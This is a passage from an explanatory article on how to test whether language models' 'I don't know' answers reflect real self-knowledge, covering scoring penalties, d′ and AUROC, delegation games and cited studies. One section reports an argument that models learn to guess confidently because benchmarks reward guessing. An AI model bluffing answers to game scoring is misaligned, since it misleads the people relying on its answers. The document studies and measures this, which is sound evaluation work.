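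The two options also differ in meaning. "The image is too unclear" describes the photograph, and in thick fog it's true for any viewer. That makes it closer to "cannot be determined" than to "I don't know". It may also give a weak model something concrete to check. Fauzan and Surya conclude that an abstention option works best when it includes the reason for abstaining, but their evidence comes mainly from Qwen3-VL-2B, and the wording made almost no difference to Gemma-4-E2B.

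Both wordings stayed in the last slot, so a simple preference for that slot would have affected them equally. It could still have magnified the difference between them, because the recorded answer was the option with the highest probability. When the named objects are nearly tied, a small change in the probability of option E can change many answers. Testing both wordings in all five slots would show whether the last slot magnified the difference.

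Ling and colleagues found no detectable difference between "Unknown" and "I don't know", but their instructions already mentioned an undetermined outcome. Fauzan and Surya asked only for the letter of the correct option, so the model could infer what choosing E would mean only from the option's own text.

The type of question mattered even more than the wording. When the researchers asked about the same images in yes-or-no form ("Is the object inside the red box a dog?"), four of the five models almost stopped abstaining. At 7.8 metres in fog, they chose "too unclear" on at most 10% of questions and "I don't know" on almost none. As the fog thickened, they answered "No" to nearly everything, perhaps because "No" is a natural reply when no dog is visible. In Ling and colleagues' true/false puzzles, however, models often chose "Unknown" on puzzles they could otherwise solve. An abstention rate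 from one type of question is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

To check for wording effects, the evaluator can repeat the IDK runs with several phrasings and publish the rate for each. Rotating phrasings within a single run, as Artificial Analysis does, prevents one odd phrase from deciding the result, but averaging 85% and 53% would hide how much Qwen3-VL-2B's rate depends on the phrasing. Each phrasing also needs its own irrelevant text. For example, "I cannot eat, the soup is too salty to enjoy" would match the longer option better than "I like tea".

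### Scoring and instructions

A model can be quite unsure of an answer and still have good reason to give it. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is positive when *p*(1 + *c*) is greater than *c*, so the model should answer when

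*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so the model should always answer. A penalty of one point raises the threshold to 50%, three points to 75% and nine points to 90%. A penalty of a third of a point sets it at 25%, so a blind guess among four options has an expected score of zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same rule in reverse. They start from the confidence *t* that the evaluator wants and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula makes it 3.)

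The main argument from Kalai and colleagues concerns tests that don't penalise wrong answers, where guessing can raise a score but never lower it. They compare a hypothetical model that always signals its uncertainty correctly with one that is identical except that it guesses whenever it's unsure. The second gets the higher score. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking scheme an honest "I don't know" might still rank below a passable answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues believe that models guess so often because developers optimise them for tests like these.

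That argument is based on incentives; the researchers did not train the same model under two marking schemes and compare how often it abstained. Current models also differ widely in how often they guess, as the AA-Omniscience results show, so developers evidently have some freedom to resist the incentive. But the argument does identify a real difficulty in interpreting abstention rates. A marking scheme can influence a model's answers only if the prompt describes it or the model's training has already built in something similar. If the evaluator deducts points without mentioning the penalty in the prompt, the model will have used whatever threshold it already had.

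Models with equal self-knowledge can therefore abstain at very different rates. Take three invented models that have the same confidence in their answers to 200 questions: 95% on 60, 70% on 60, 40% on 40 and 25% on 40. These confidence levels are accurate, so each model gets on average 125 questions right and 75 wrong in the forced-choice run. The models differ only in how confident they must be before they answer.

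| | Needs 30% | Needs 50% | Needs 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Abstains where the forced answer was right | 8% | 21% | 54% |
| Abstains where the forced answer was wrong | 40% | 72% | 96% |
| Abstention gap | 32 points | 51 points | 42 points |
| Score with no penalty | 115 | 99 | 57 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 70 | 78 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −20 | 36 | 48 |

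Each model comes first under one of the three marking schemes. The abstention gap also varies by 19 points, although the models are equally good at identifying which questions they can answer. The next section describes some measures that don't depend on the threshold.

The evaluator can check for a threshold effect by stating the marking scheme in the prompt and then varying it. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only above a stated confidence and specifying the penalty for mistakes. If a model can use its own confidence, its abstention rate should increase as the stated threshold rises from zero to 50%, 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues call this ability "behavioral calibration" and propose to audit it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

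A rising abstention rate isn't enough to show real uncertainty, since a stern instruction might make a model abstain more on any question. A closer test is to check the model's forced-choice accuracy on the questions it answers at a threshold of 50% but skips at 75%. That accuracy should be between 50% and 75%. For the models in the table, these would be the 60 questions with a confidence of 70%. If a model skipped the extra questions at random, its accuracy on them would be about 82%, the same as on all the questions it answered at the 50% threshold.

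This check has to stay separate from the irrelevant-text runs because its instruction mentions an "I don't know" option, which those runs don't have. If the evaluator rewrites the instruction to offer zero points for option E, choosing that option becomes a sensible way to abstain, even though its text is "I like tea".

### Reluctance to choose "none of the above"

A model might have accurate confidence in its answers but rarely choose an abstaining option, regardless of any penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention gap would then be close to zero, and the evaluator would find no self-knowledge even though the model may have a lot of it. Most research on this reluctance concerns "none of the above", so it provides only indirect evidence about "I don't know".

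The earliest evidence is from 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely. They suggested this was because an ordinary question only requires a model to compare the listed answers, while choosing "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each one is correct. Yet when they showed the same model a single proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false, its probabilities were accurate except near the extremes. The model could judge individual answers fairly well, but that ability didn't carry over to the "none of the above" option.

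*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports a similar failure in a wider range of models. When "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, models generally failed to choose it, except for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The proposed explanation is that a model selects the best of the listed answers even when all of them are wrong.

A year later, *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test, which gave 28 models three versions of MMLU questions. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions. It fell to 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, and to 67.4% when it replaced a wrong one. Even DeepSeek-V3, which did best when the correct answer was replaced, dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 80.2% to 20.6%, which is worse than blind guessing.

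Some of this drop may come from unsuitable questions. The researchers used GPT-4o to decide which questions could sensibly include "None of the above", and on a sample of 200 it agreed with human judges only 72.4% of the time. For instance, once "a fetus" is removed from the options, "an embryo" may look close enough to be right. The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics, probably because a model can calculate the answer first and then find that it isn't listed.

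In the third version, "None of the above" replaced a wrong answer, and average accuracy fell by 6.4 points. If models simply avoided "None of the above", accuracy should have risen, because they would have had one fewer tempting wrong answer. Models must sometimes have chosen "None of the above" when the correct answer was listed, so they were also poor at judging when to use it.

Tam and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on examples of all three versions, using pairs of right and wrong responses. When "None of the above" was correct, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.6%, so the model had mostly learned to use an option it had underused, rather than gained knowledge. But when "None of the above" was wrong, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model choosing that option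 more often, whether or not it was correct.

The wording of this option also affects accuracy. The untuned Llama model was right 32.3% of the time when the correct option read "None of the above" and 13.4% when it read "Answer not found". For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 47.6% and 37.6%.

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple sums with two answers, both wrong, and told them to reply only with A or B. To succeed, a model had to disobey by pointing out that neither answer was right or by giving the correct one. The results show how strongly an instruction can suppress an objection that a model is able to make, but they don't measure the use of "none of the above" or "I don't know", since neither was offered.

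Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected on 99% of questions when the prompt warned that the answer might be missing, and on 0.1% without the warning. GPT-4o objected on fewer than 1% either way. Both models got every sum right when the correct answer was one of the two options, so they could add. Small changes in the instruction also affected how often models objected. Llama 3.1-405B objected on 42.5% of a set of sums with the original prompt and on an average of 80.2% across six similar prompts. After further training, the objection rate fell from 99% to 16% in one family of mathematics models but ended at 100% in another.

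In one variation, Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with random nouns, such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku picked a noun every time, while Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always refused. The first two models would presumably have ignored "chair" if the right number had been available. But their behaviour matters for the irrelevant-text control, because a model told to pick a letter may pick an absurd option when it sees no good one. Similarly, 14 of 50 human volunteers answered three trick questions hidden among 27 ordinary ones without noticing any of them.

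### Reluctance to choose "I don't know"

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) directly compared "None of the above" and "I don't know" in three small models, using each as an option to stop selecting answers. The questions have several correct answers, and the model picks one at a time. The stopping option is added after the first pick.

"None of the above" worked slightly better than "I don't know". The models found exactly the right set of answers on 20% to 29% of questions with "None of the above", and on 18% to 28% with "I don't know". They also needed 2% to 5% more steps with "I don't know", because they kept picking answers for longer. Xu and colleagues infer that models prefer a wrong answer to "I don't know".

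A simpler explanation is that "None of the above" accurately describes the remaining options once a model has picked all the correct answers. A model that knew the answers would have no reason to choose "I don't know". The result shows that "I don't know" is a less suitable way to end a list, which has little to do with whether models use it when they are uncertain.

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examined whether listing answers discourages abstention. It used 1,500 questions with no true answer about 300 images of impossible or fictional things. One question, for example, asks what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. In one version, the prompt listed four invalid answers and told the model to return the number 5 if its answer matched phrases such as "The answer is unknown." The other version kept this instruction but listed no answers. The ranges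 below cover three categories of image.

| Model | Abstained with listed answers | Abstained without listed answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48–74% | 69–93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14–34% | 50–81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15–29% | 47–70% |
| LLaVA 7B | 0–4% | 95–98% |

All four models abstained far more when the prompt listed no answers. A plausible wrong answer may be enough to keep a model from abstaining when it doesn't know the right one. But both prompts also told the model to write only an option number, and the prompt without listed answers mentioned only the number 5, for "I don't know". A model that just followed the format would have returned 5 whatever the question.

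This is probably what LLaVA did. The researchers gave it 1,000 answerable questions without listed answers, and it abstained on 97% of them, about the same rate as on the unanswerable ones. When the prompt listed answers, it mostly picked the first. Neither result is evidence about its self-knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on only 15% of the answerable questions, so its higher rate on the unanswerable ones reflects a difference between the two sets. But like AbstentionBench, this test mostly measures how well models spot defective questions.

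To check whether reluctance is hiding a model's uncertainty, the evaluator can include unanswerable questions. For example, the Tbilisi question could name an invented town and keep the same four rivers and "I don't know" as the options. A model that still picks a river most of the time is reluctant to use "I don't know", so its low abstention rate on real questions can't count as evidence that it lacks self-knowledge. Fauzan and Surya ran such a test by replacing each photograph with plain grey. On the questions with four named objects, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I don't know" only 45% of the time, while the other four models chose it at least 99% of the time. Qwen3-VL-2B's low rate in fog was therefore at least partly due to reluctance.

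The evaluator can also ask the ordinary questions again without any options and count how often the model declines to answer. The prompt should ask for a short written answer, so that declining isn't the only reply that fits the format. If a model declines many questions where it never chose the IDK option, the list of answers was suppressing its abstentions. This run needs easy questions as well as hard ones, because otherwise a model that declines everything, like LLaVA, would appear to have a lot of uncertainty that the options had suppressed.

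## Testing whether the answer tracks what the model knows

A model that passes both controls responds to the words "I don't know", but it may still choose them on the wrong questions. It might abstain on the Tbilisi question, which it can answer, and name the wrong river for a town it knows nothing about. Its abstentions show self-knowledge only if they fall mainly on questions it can't answer. The abstention gap measures this, but the gap also depends on how readily a model abstains, as the three invented models with different confidence thresholds showed.

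### Sensitivity and willingness to abstain

Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers have the same problem, and they often use signal detection theory to solve it. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the theory to language models. The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well an observer tells two states apart, from the *criterion*, how much evidence the observer needs before responding. With an IDK option, the two states are questions the model gets wrong and questions it gets right, and the response is to abstain.

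The calculation has four steps:

1. The evaluator uses the forced-choice run to sort the questions into those the model got wrong and those it got right.
2. The *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of the wrong questions on which the model abstains. The *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of the right questions on which it abstains.
3. A function *z* turns each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for a rate of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.
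4. Sensitivity is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the criterion is *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A model that abstains equally often on both groups has a *d*′ of zero. *c* is positive when the model tends to answer and negative when it tends to abstain. Some papers count answering a question correctly as the hit, which reverses the sign of *c* but leaves *d*′ the same.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, describe a *d*′ of about 0.5 as low, 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 or more as nearly perfect. They gave trivia questions to three commercial models, since replaced by newer ones, and asked each model in a separate conversation whether it knew the answer. The table counts "No" as an abstention. All columns except *d*′ are calculated from the published rates and rounded.

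| Model | "No" when its answer was wrong | "No" when its answer was right | Gap | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 16% | 32 points | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.2 | 23% | 5% | 18 points | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 3% | 9 points | 0.68 | 1.54 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.2 were about equally good at distinguishing what they knew from what they didn't. The gap was much larger for Claude because GPT 5.2 answered "I don't know" less readily. Gemini 3 Flash was the worst at making the distinction and answered "I don't know" least readily.

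Counting how often a model's claims about whether it knew the answer matched its results would have put Gemini first, at 90.7%. But Gemini answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored higher by claiming to know every answer.

The three invented models from the previous section can show how these measures behave when only the threshold differs.

| | Needs 30% confidence | Needs 50% | Needs 75% |
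|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 40% | 72% | 96% |
| False-alarm rate | 8% | 21% | 54% |
| Abstention gap | 32 points | 51 points | 42 points |
| *d*′ | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| *c* | 0.83 | 0.12 | −0.93 |
| Share of questions answered | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 72% | 83% | 95% |

The criterion falls steadily as the models become more willing to abstain. Ideally *d*′ would be the same for all three, but it rises from 1.15 to 1.64. The formula assumes that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, but these models have only four confidence levels. Cacioli found that real models can break the assumption too, as the two curves had clearly different widths in some of the four small open models tested.

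The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, avoids this assumption. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The AUROC is 0.82 for all three invented models. To calculate it, the evaluator needs a confidence score for each answer, not just a record of which questions the model answered with "I don't know".

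Calibration is a different property from sensitivity. Cacioli gives the example of a model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that the reverse is also possible. A model that reported 40% confidence in every right answer and 30% in every wrong one would be badly calibrated but perfectly sensitive.

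A hit or false-alarm rate of 0% or 100% makes *d*′ infinite, so researchers usually apply a small correction before comparing models, such as adding 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of questions. A model's *d*′ also tends to depend on how good it is at the task itself, so a difference between a weak model and a strong one is hard to interpret without an adjustment. Psychologists adjust for this with a measure called meta-*d*′, but Cacioli argues that it only makes sense when each question has two possible answers.

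### Accuracy and the share of questions answered

Abstaining on the right questions should make the remaining answers more accurate. The invented models get 62.5% right when they answer everything, and the last two rows of the table show accuracy rising to 72%, 83% and 95% as they answer less. These are points on a single curve, because the models have the same information and differ only in how often they abstain. If they had abstained at random, accuracy would have stayed at about 62.5% however few questions they answered.

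One run with an IDK option gives one point on such a curve. The evaluator can draw a full curve from the forced-choice run by ranking the questions by the model's confidence and removing the least confident answers first. If the IDK point falls well below that curve, the model's probabilities contain information that the model doesn't use when deciding whether to abstain.

GPT-4o's abstentions seem to have tracked its knowledge only weakly in an experiment reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. When it was then allowed to abstain by replying "5", it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, a gain of only 5.4 points. If the answers it still gave were the same as before, it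 abstained on about 63% of the questions it had got wrong and 53% of those it had got right, for a *d*′ of about 0.26.

The model's probabilities were far more informative, with an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, the model would have been over 90% accurate if it had answered only the 43.4% of questions it was most confident about. Some of the shortfall may come from the prompt, which made "5" mean something closer to "none of the above" than to "I don't know". The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and told the model to choose 5 if it saw no clearly correct answer.

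A more accurate model doesn't necessarily have more informative confidence. In Cacioli's tests of four models on trivia questions, Gemma-2 had the highest accuracy (63%) and the lowest AUROC (0.76), while the base version of Llama-3 had the lowest accuracy (48%) and the highest AUROC (0.85). Marking errors can distort such comparisons. An earlier version of the paper used an automatic marker that missed 53% of one model's right answers, partly because it failed to find them inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected the marks, Mistral fell from first to third on a related measure of how informative the models' confidence was. Multiple-choice tests largely avoid this problem because the marker only has to read a letter.

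### Letting models pass questions to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models can act on their uncertainty without having to express it. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a simulated teammate, with the goal of getting the team as many right answers as possible. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate got each one right, so the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy. A model that recognises its uncertainty should answer the questions that are easy for it and delegate those that are hard.

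Ackerman tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 on 447 difficult science problems and 500 obscure factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. A baseline test without the option to delegate showed which questions each model got right.

The main result is a partial correlation between getting a question right in the baseline test and choosing to answer it in the game, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's subject and length. Zero means no relationship and 1 is the maximum. Many models had a correlation reliably above zero, but the highest was only 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better.

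Correctness is only a rough guide to a model's confidence. For models whose probabilities are available, Ackerman also measured how evenly each one spread its probability over the four options in the baseline test. The correlation between this measure and the decision to delegate was nearly 0.5 for the best model.

Delegating well should let the team beat both the model and the teammate working alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on the short-answer factual ones. The other models fell short partly because many had a poor criterion for delegating. Some hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and others delegated too much. Models also gave a different answer than they had in the baseline test on nearly 30% of the questions they kept, so their confidence during the game may have differed too.

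Early results suggested that multiple-choice questions made the task much easier. An interim report on the experiments, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, compared each model's accuracy on the questions it kept with its accuracy on the whole set. Eight of 11 models improved on the multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on the short-answer factual questions. Because those sets differed in both subject and format, the next experiments tested each subject in the other format. Several models succeeded on the factual questions when they could see the options, while most did worse on the science questions without them.

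Much of this difference came from how willing models were to answer in each format and how often guesses were right, rather than from sensitivity. A short-answer guess at an obscure name or date is almost always wrong. The formats looked much more alike when the analysis compared each decision to delegate with the baseline result. Ackerman's final paper found no statistically significant difference between them (*p* = 0.08), or between factual and reasoning questions (*p* = 0.32). A real difference between the formats is still possible, but these results give little reason to think that models can judge their knowledge only when they see a list of answers.

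### Surface signs of difficulty

A model could do fairly well at the Delegate Game without using any information about its own state. It may have learned from its training text that people find certain kinds of question hard, such as those on quantum chemistry or the exact date of a minor event, and it could delegate questions that look hard. The same strategy could produce a high *d*′ on a test with an IDK option if the questions that look hard are usually the ones the model gets wrong.

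Ackerman's main analysis adjusts for several such signs: the subject, the type of answer, human ratings of difficulty, the length of the question and the share of characters that aren't letters. For models whose probabilities are available, it also adjusts for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The correlations of up to 0.3 and nearly 0.5 were calculated after these adjustments.

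The surface signs still had a strong influence, often at least as strong as that of the model's own confidence. Nearly 30% of the signs that significantly predicted delegation were misleading, because they marked questions on which the model did better than average. For example, several models delegated factual questions more often when the answers were numerical, although they did relatively well on these.

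Ackerman also tried a simpler "Pass Game", which is closer to a test with an IDK option. The model had no teammate. It earned a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one, and could choose to pass. The results were broadly similar, but decisions to pass depended more on how hard the question would seem to people in general. An ordinary IDK option may therefore lead models to rely more on surface signs of difficulty than the Delegate Game does.

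A correlation could also arise because the replies compete for probability. If none of the letters A to D has a high probability, the letter for delegating may become the most probable reply, just as the last option did on the Tbilisi question when no river stood out. Ackerman checked this by having some of the models first choose only between answering and delegating, and showing them the question again if they chose to answer. The correlation became weaker but generally remained.

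Kumaran and colleagues used a different set of controls for GPT-4o. They measured how easily a search could find relevant information, summarised each question's meaning and structure in ten numbers, and estimated each question's difficulty by having the model answer it 20 times with the options in different orders. The model's confidence in the forced-choice run predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as any of these controls.

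The weak effect of difficulty still leaves some doubt. A model that gets a question right in most of the 20 orders probably knows the answer, so abstention should fall as the share of orders it gets right rises. But that share alone explained only about 2% of the variation in abstention, compared with about 11% for confidence in a single order. Position bias can raise or lower confidence in a single order, so some of the link between confidence and abstention may be due to the order of the options.

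A result from another model, Gemma 3 27B, is harder to explain by the wording of the question. Kumaran and colleagues could estimate the model's confidence fairly well from its internal activity just before it answered, but they could estimate almost nothing from its activity at the end of the question, before it had seen the options. If confidence came mainly from how hard the question looked, they should have been able to estimate it at that earlier point too. The options may contain surface signs of their own, though, such as one answer that is obviously out of place.

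The researchers then changed the model's internal activity while leaving the questions alone, so a difference in wording couldn't explain the result. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an ordinary answer to abstaining and 25 on which that preference was slight. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two groups, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity on new questions. Without this change, Gemma abstained on 28% of the new questions. The rate fell to 7% when they shifted the activity most strongly towards confidence and rose to 66.5% when they shifted it most strongly the other way.

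This shows that an internal signal can control abstention, but the signal may not be confidence in the answer. The researchers selected the questions by comparing the best answer with the option to abstain, so they may have found a direction that makes the reply "5" more or less likely. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the ordinary answers, but that measure includes the probability of "5", so it partly duplicates the outcome.

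Accuracy also changed little. When Gemma answered a third of the questions, it got 59% of those right, and when it answered 93%, it got 54% right. The extra answers were right about 51% of the time. The intervention greatly changed how often the model answered, but the questions it had declined were only slightly harder than the ones it had already answered.

No list of surface signs can be complete, and Ackerman accepts that some models may have learned in training which subjects they are bad at. An evaluator could also check whether a model's abstentions predict its own errors better than those of another model of similar accuracy. If they do, they contain information about that model in particular. If they predict both models' errors equally well, they probably reflect general difficulty. Models trained on similar text will make many of the same mistakes, so the evaluator should look most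 closely at questions that only one of the two gets right.

### Whether different tests agree

If a model's "I don't know" reflects a real gap in its knowledge, other methods should find the same gap. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six methods on small and medium-sized open models:

- reading the probability of the answer
- asking the model for a confidence score
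- training a classifier on the model's internal activity
- asking the model whether its answer was correct
- asking whether it needed more information
- adding a "none of the above" option and treating its selection as a sign of ignorance

Each method classified the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions as known or unknown to the model.

In the worst cases, two methods agreed on only 7% of questions. This happened, for example, with the confidence score and "none of the above" when Mistral-7B was tested on everyday common sense. On general exam questions, the same two methods agreed 54% of the time for the same model.

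Agreement of 7% is far below the 50% that two coin tosses would produce. It can happen only if one method classifies nearly everything as known and the other classifies nearly everything as unknown. Zhao and colleagues confirm that the methods had very different rejection rates, and that some automatically chosen thresholds were so extreme that the method rejected or accepted almost every question. The low agreement therefore mainly reflects a difference in criterion. To compare sensitivity, the evaluator could set each method to reject the same share of questions, such as the least certain 30%, and count how many questions both reject.

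High agreement can be just as misleading. The "none of the above" method and the question about needing more information agreed on 62% to 89% of questions, the highest rates in the experiment. But two methods that each reject a random 10% of questions would agree 82% of the time, because both would accept most questions.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether each method gave the same verdict after a trivial change to the prompt. When the ordinary options were shuffled, the "none of the above" method gave Mistral the same verdict on 93% of exam questions. But of the questions on which Mistral chose "none of the above" in at least one of the two runs, only 25% got that answer in both. Mistral must therefore have chosen it on about 6% of questions in each run. If it had chosen at random at that rate, the overlap would have been about 3% rather than 25%, so its choices depended on the question,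 though not very reliably. Extra spaces and typing errors reduced the overlap as much as shuffling did, which suggests that many of these choices were close calls that any small change could reverse.

This instability may not show up in an overall score. One common score combines the share of rejected questions that the model got wrong with the share of its wrong answers that the method caught. For the method that asks a model whether its answer was correct, this score was 0.50 both before and after the small changes to the prompt, but shuffling the options changed the verdict on 37% of the questions. An evaluator who repeats an IDK test should therefore check whether the model abstains on the same questions, as well as whether the rates and *d*′ stay the same.

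Park and colleagues tested whether self-knowledge carries over from one format to another. They trained small open models on trivia questions, each paired with a separate question asking whether the model knew the answer. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each one, and shifted the model towards the higher-scoring copies. A correct trivia answer earned one point, and so did an accurate "Yes" or "No" about whether the model knew it. Because correct answers earned a point, a model couldn't gain by deliberately answering wrongly and then saying "No".

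After training, *d*′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02 for the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and from 0.64 to 0.94 for the seven-billion version. The researchers then asked only the trivia question and told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, an instruction that had never appeared in training. The table shows how often the model's choice between answering and saying "I don't know" matched whether it was correct. The last column shows how often three things agreed: whether the model's ordinary answer was right, whether it claimed to know the answer, and whether it gave one under the new instruction.

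| Size of Qwen2.5 | Match under the new instruction, before and after training | All three agree, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 52% → 65% | 31% → 46% |
| 3 billion | 60% → 78% | 29% → 60% |
| 7 billion | 60% → 67% | 35% → 55% |

These gains suggest that training taught the models more than how to respond to one form of question. But they are gains in raw agreement rates, which Park and colleagues criticise because a model can raise them by changing how often it claims to know. After training, the largest model answered 60.7% of ordinary questions correctly. If it had claimed to know everything and never said "I don't know", all three would have agreed on 60.7% of questions, more than the 55% it achieved. A *d*′ for the "I don't know" replies would be better evidence.

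The researchers also tested whether the model was relying on one surface sign, familiarity. A model may claim to know an answer because the names in the question are familiar, whether or not it can recall the fact. To control for this, they taught the smallest model half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, which it couldn't have seen before. They then gave it the self-knowledge training on only ordinary trivia. Its *d*′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

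Using invented questions rules out familiarity from the model's original training, but not familiarity from the lesson. The model got about 51% of the invented questions right after learning half of them, so the test probably included both halves. The model could have told the halves apart by recognising questions it had seen before, without checking whether it could recall the answers.

### The same dispute about animals

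Ackerman based the Delegate Game on animal experiments that psychologists have argued about for decades. In a typical experiment, a monkey judges whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse, and can use a third response to skip the trial. Monkeys tend to skip patterns near the boundary between dense and sparse, where they make the most mistakes. Some researchers took this as a sign that the monkeys were aware of being uncertain.

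The associative explanation is that the animal has learned to skip patterns near the boundary because answering them brings food only about half the time and mistakes bring a delay. Researchers tried to prevent such learning by withholding feedback until the end of a block of trials. But in 2012, Mike Le Pelley's *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* showed that a simple model of learning from rewards could reproduce the monkeys' behaviour even in that kind of experiment.

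Robert Hampton's *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001) made this explanation harder to apply. Two monkeys each saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining the test earned a guaranteed but less attractive reward. The monkeys had to choose before they saw the test, so they couldn't judge its difficulty from the test itself. On some trials they had to take the test, which served the same purpose as a forced-choice run. Both monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen the test than when they had no choice. They also declined much more often when Hampton had shown them no picture.

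A critic can still reply that a faint memory is itself a cue, and that the monkeys had learned from rewards to decline whenever the memory was faint. This version of the associative account accepts that the animal responds to something inside itself. The remaining dispute is whether that response requires awareness of being uncertain, which is hard to settle from a record of the animal's choices.

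### What counts as genuine

Researchers who study language models disagree in much the same way. Cacioli takes the least demanding view, that a model monitors its knowledge if some internal signal separates its right answers from its wrong ones, even if no second process examines that signal. The probability the model assigns to its answer counts as such a signal, though Cacioli acknowledges that it partly measures how fluent the answer is.

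Park and colleagues accept that relying on a question's apparent difficulty can make a model's answers more dependable, but they don't count this as the model having access to its own knowledge. Ackerman likewise looks for evidence that a model uses an internal signal, and cites work that defines introspection in terms of information that the model has and an outside observer lacks. By that standard, a model shows no introspection by avoiding every question on quantum chemistry, because anyone who knew its past results could predict that it would do poorly on them.

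Kumaran and colleagues consider a stricter possibility, that the model also evaluates its own answer. They showed each of four models its earlier answer and asked how likely it was to be right. These ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they still helped predict abstention when the researchers controlled for those probabilities. This suggests that abstention depends on more than the strength of the leading answer. The researchers say the result fits a separate process of self-evaluation but doesn't prove that one exists. Such a process may also make abstentions worse, since the ratings were less accurate than the answer probabilities.

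The least demanding standard may be enough for a business that sends unanswered questions to a person, as long as the questions stay similar. A model that abstains on all obscure geography will be useful if it usually gets obscure geography wrong. The source of the signal matters when how obscure a question looks no longer predicts whether the model knows the answer. For example, if a developer trains the model on Georgian rivers, it may still abstain on the Tbilisi question because the question looks obscure. The model may also answer confidently about a famous city whose river it never learned.

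An evaluator can test whether abstentions depend on what the model knows by changing its knowledge while keeping the questions the same. For example, the evaluator could start with 80 questions that the model can't answer and usually abstains on, then train it on 40 of them with their answers and the other 40 without, so that all 80 become equally familiar. If abstentions depend on what the model knows, they should fall sharply on the first 40 questions and stay high on the rest. If they depend on how hard or familiar a question looks, they should change by about the same amount in both groups.
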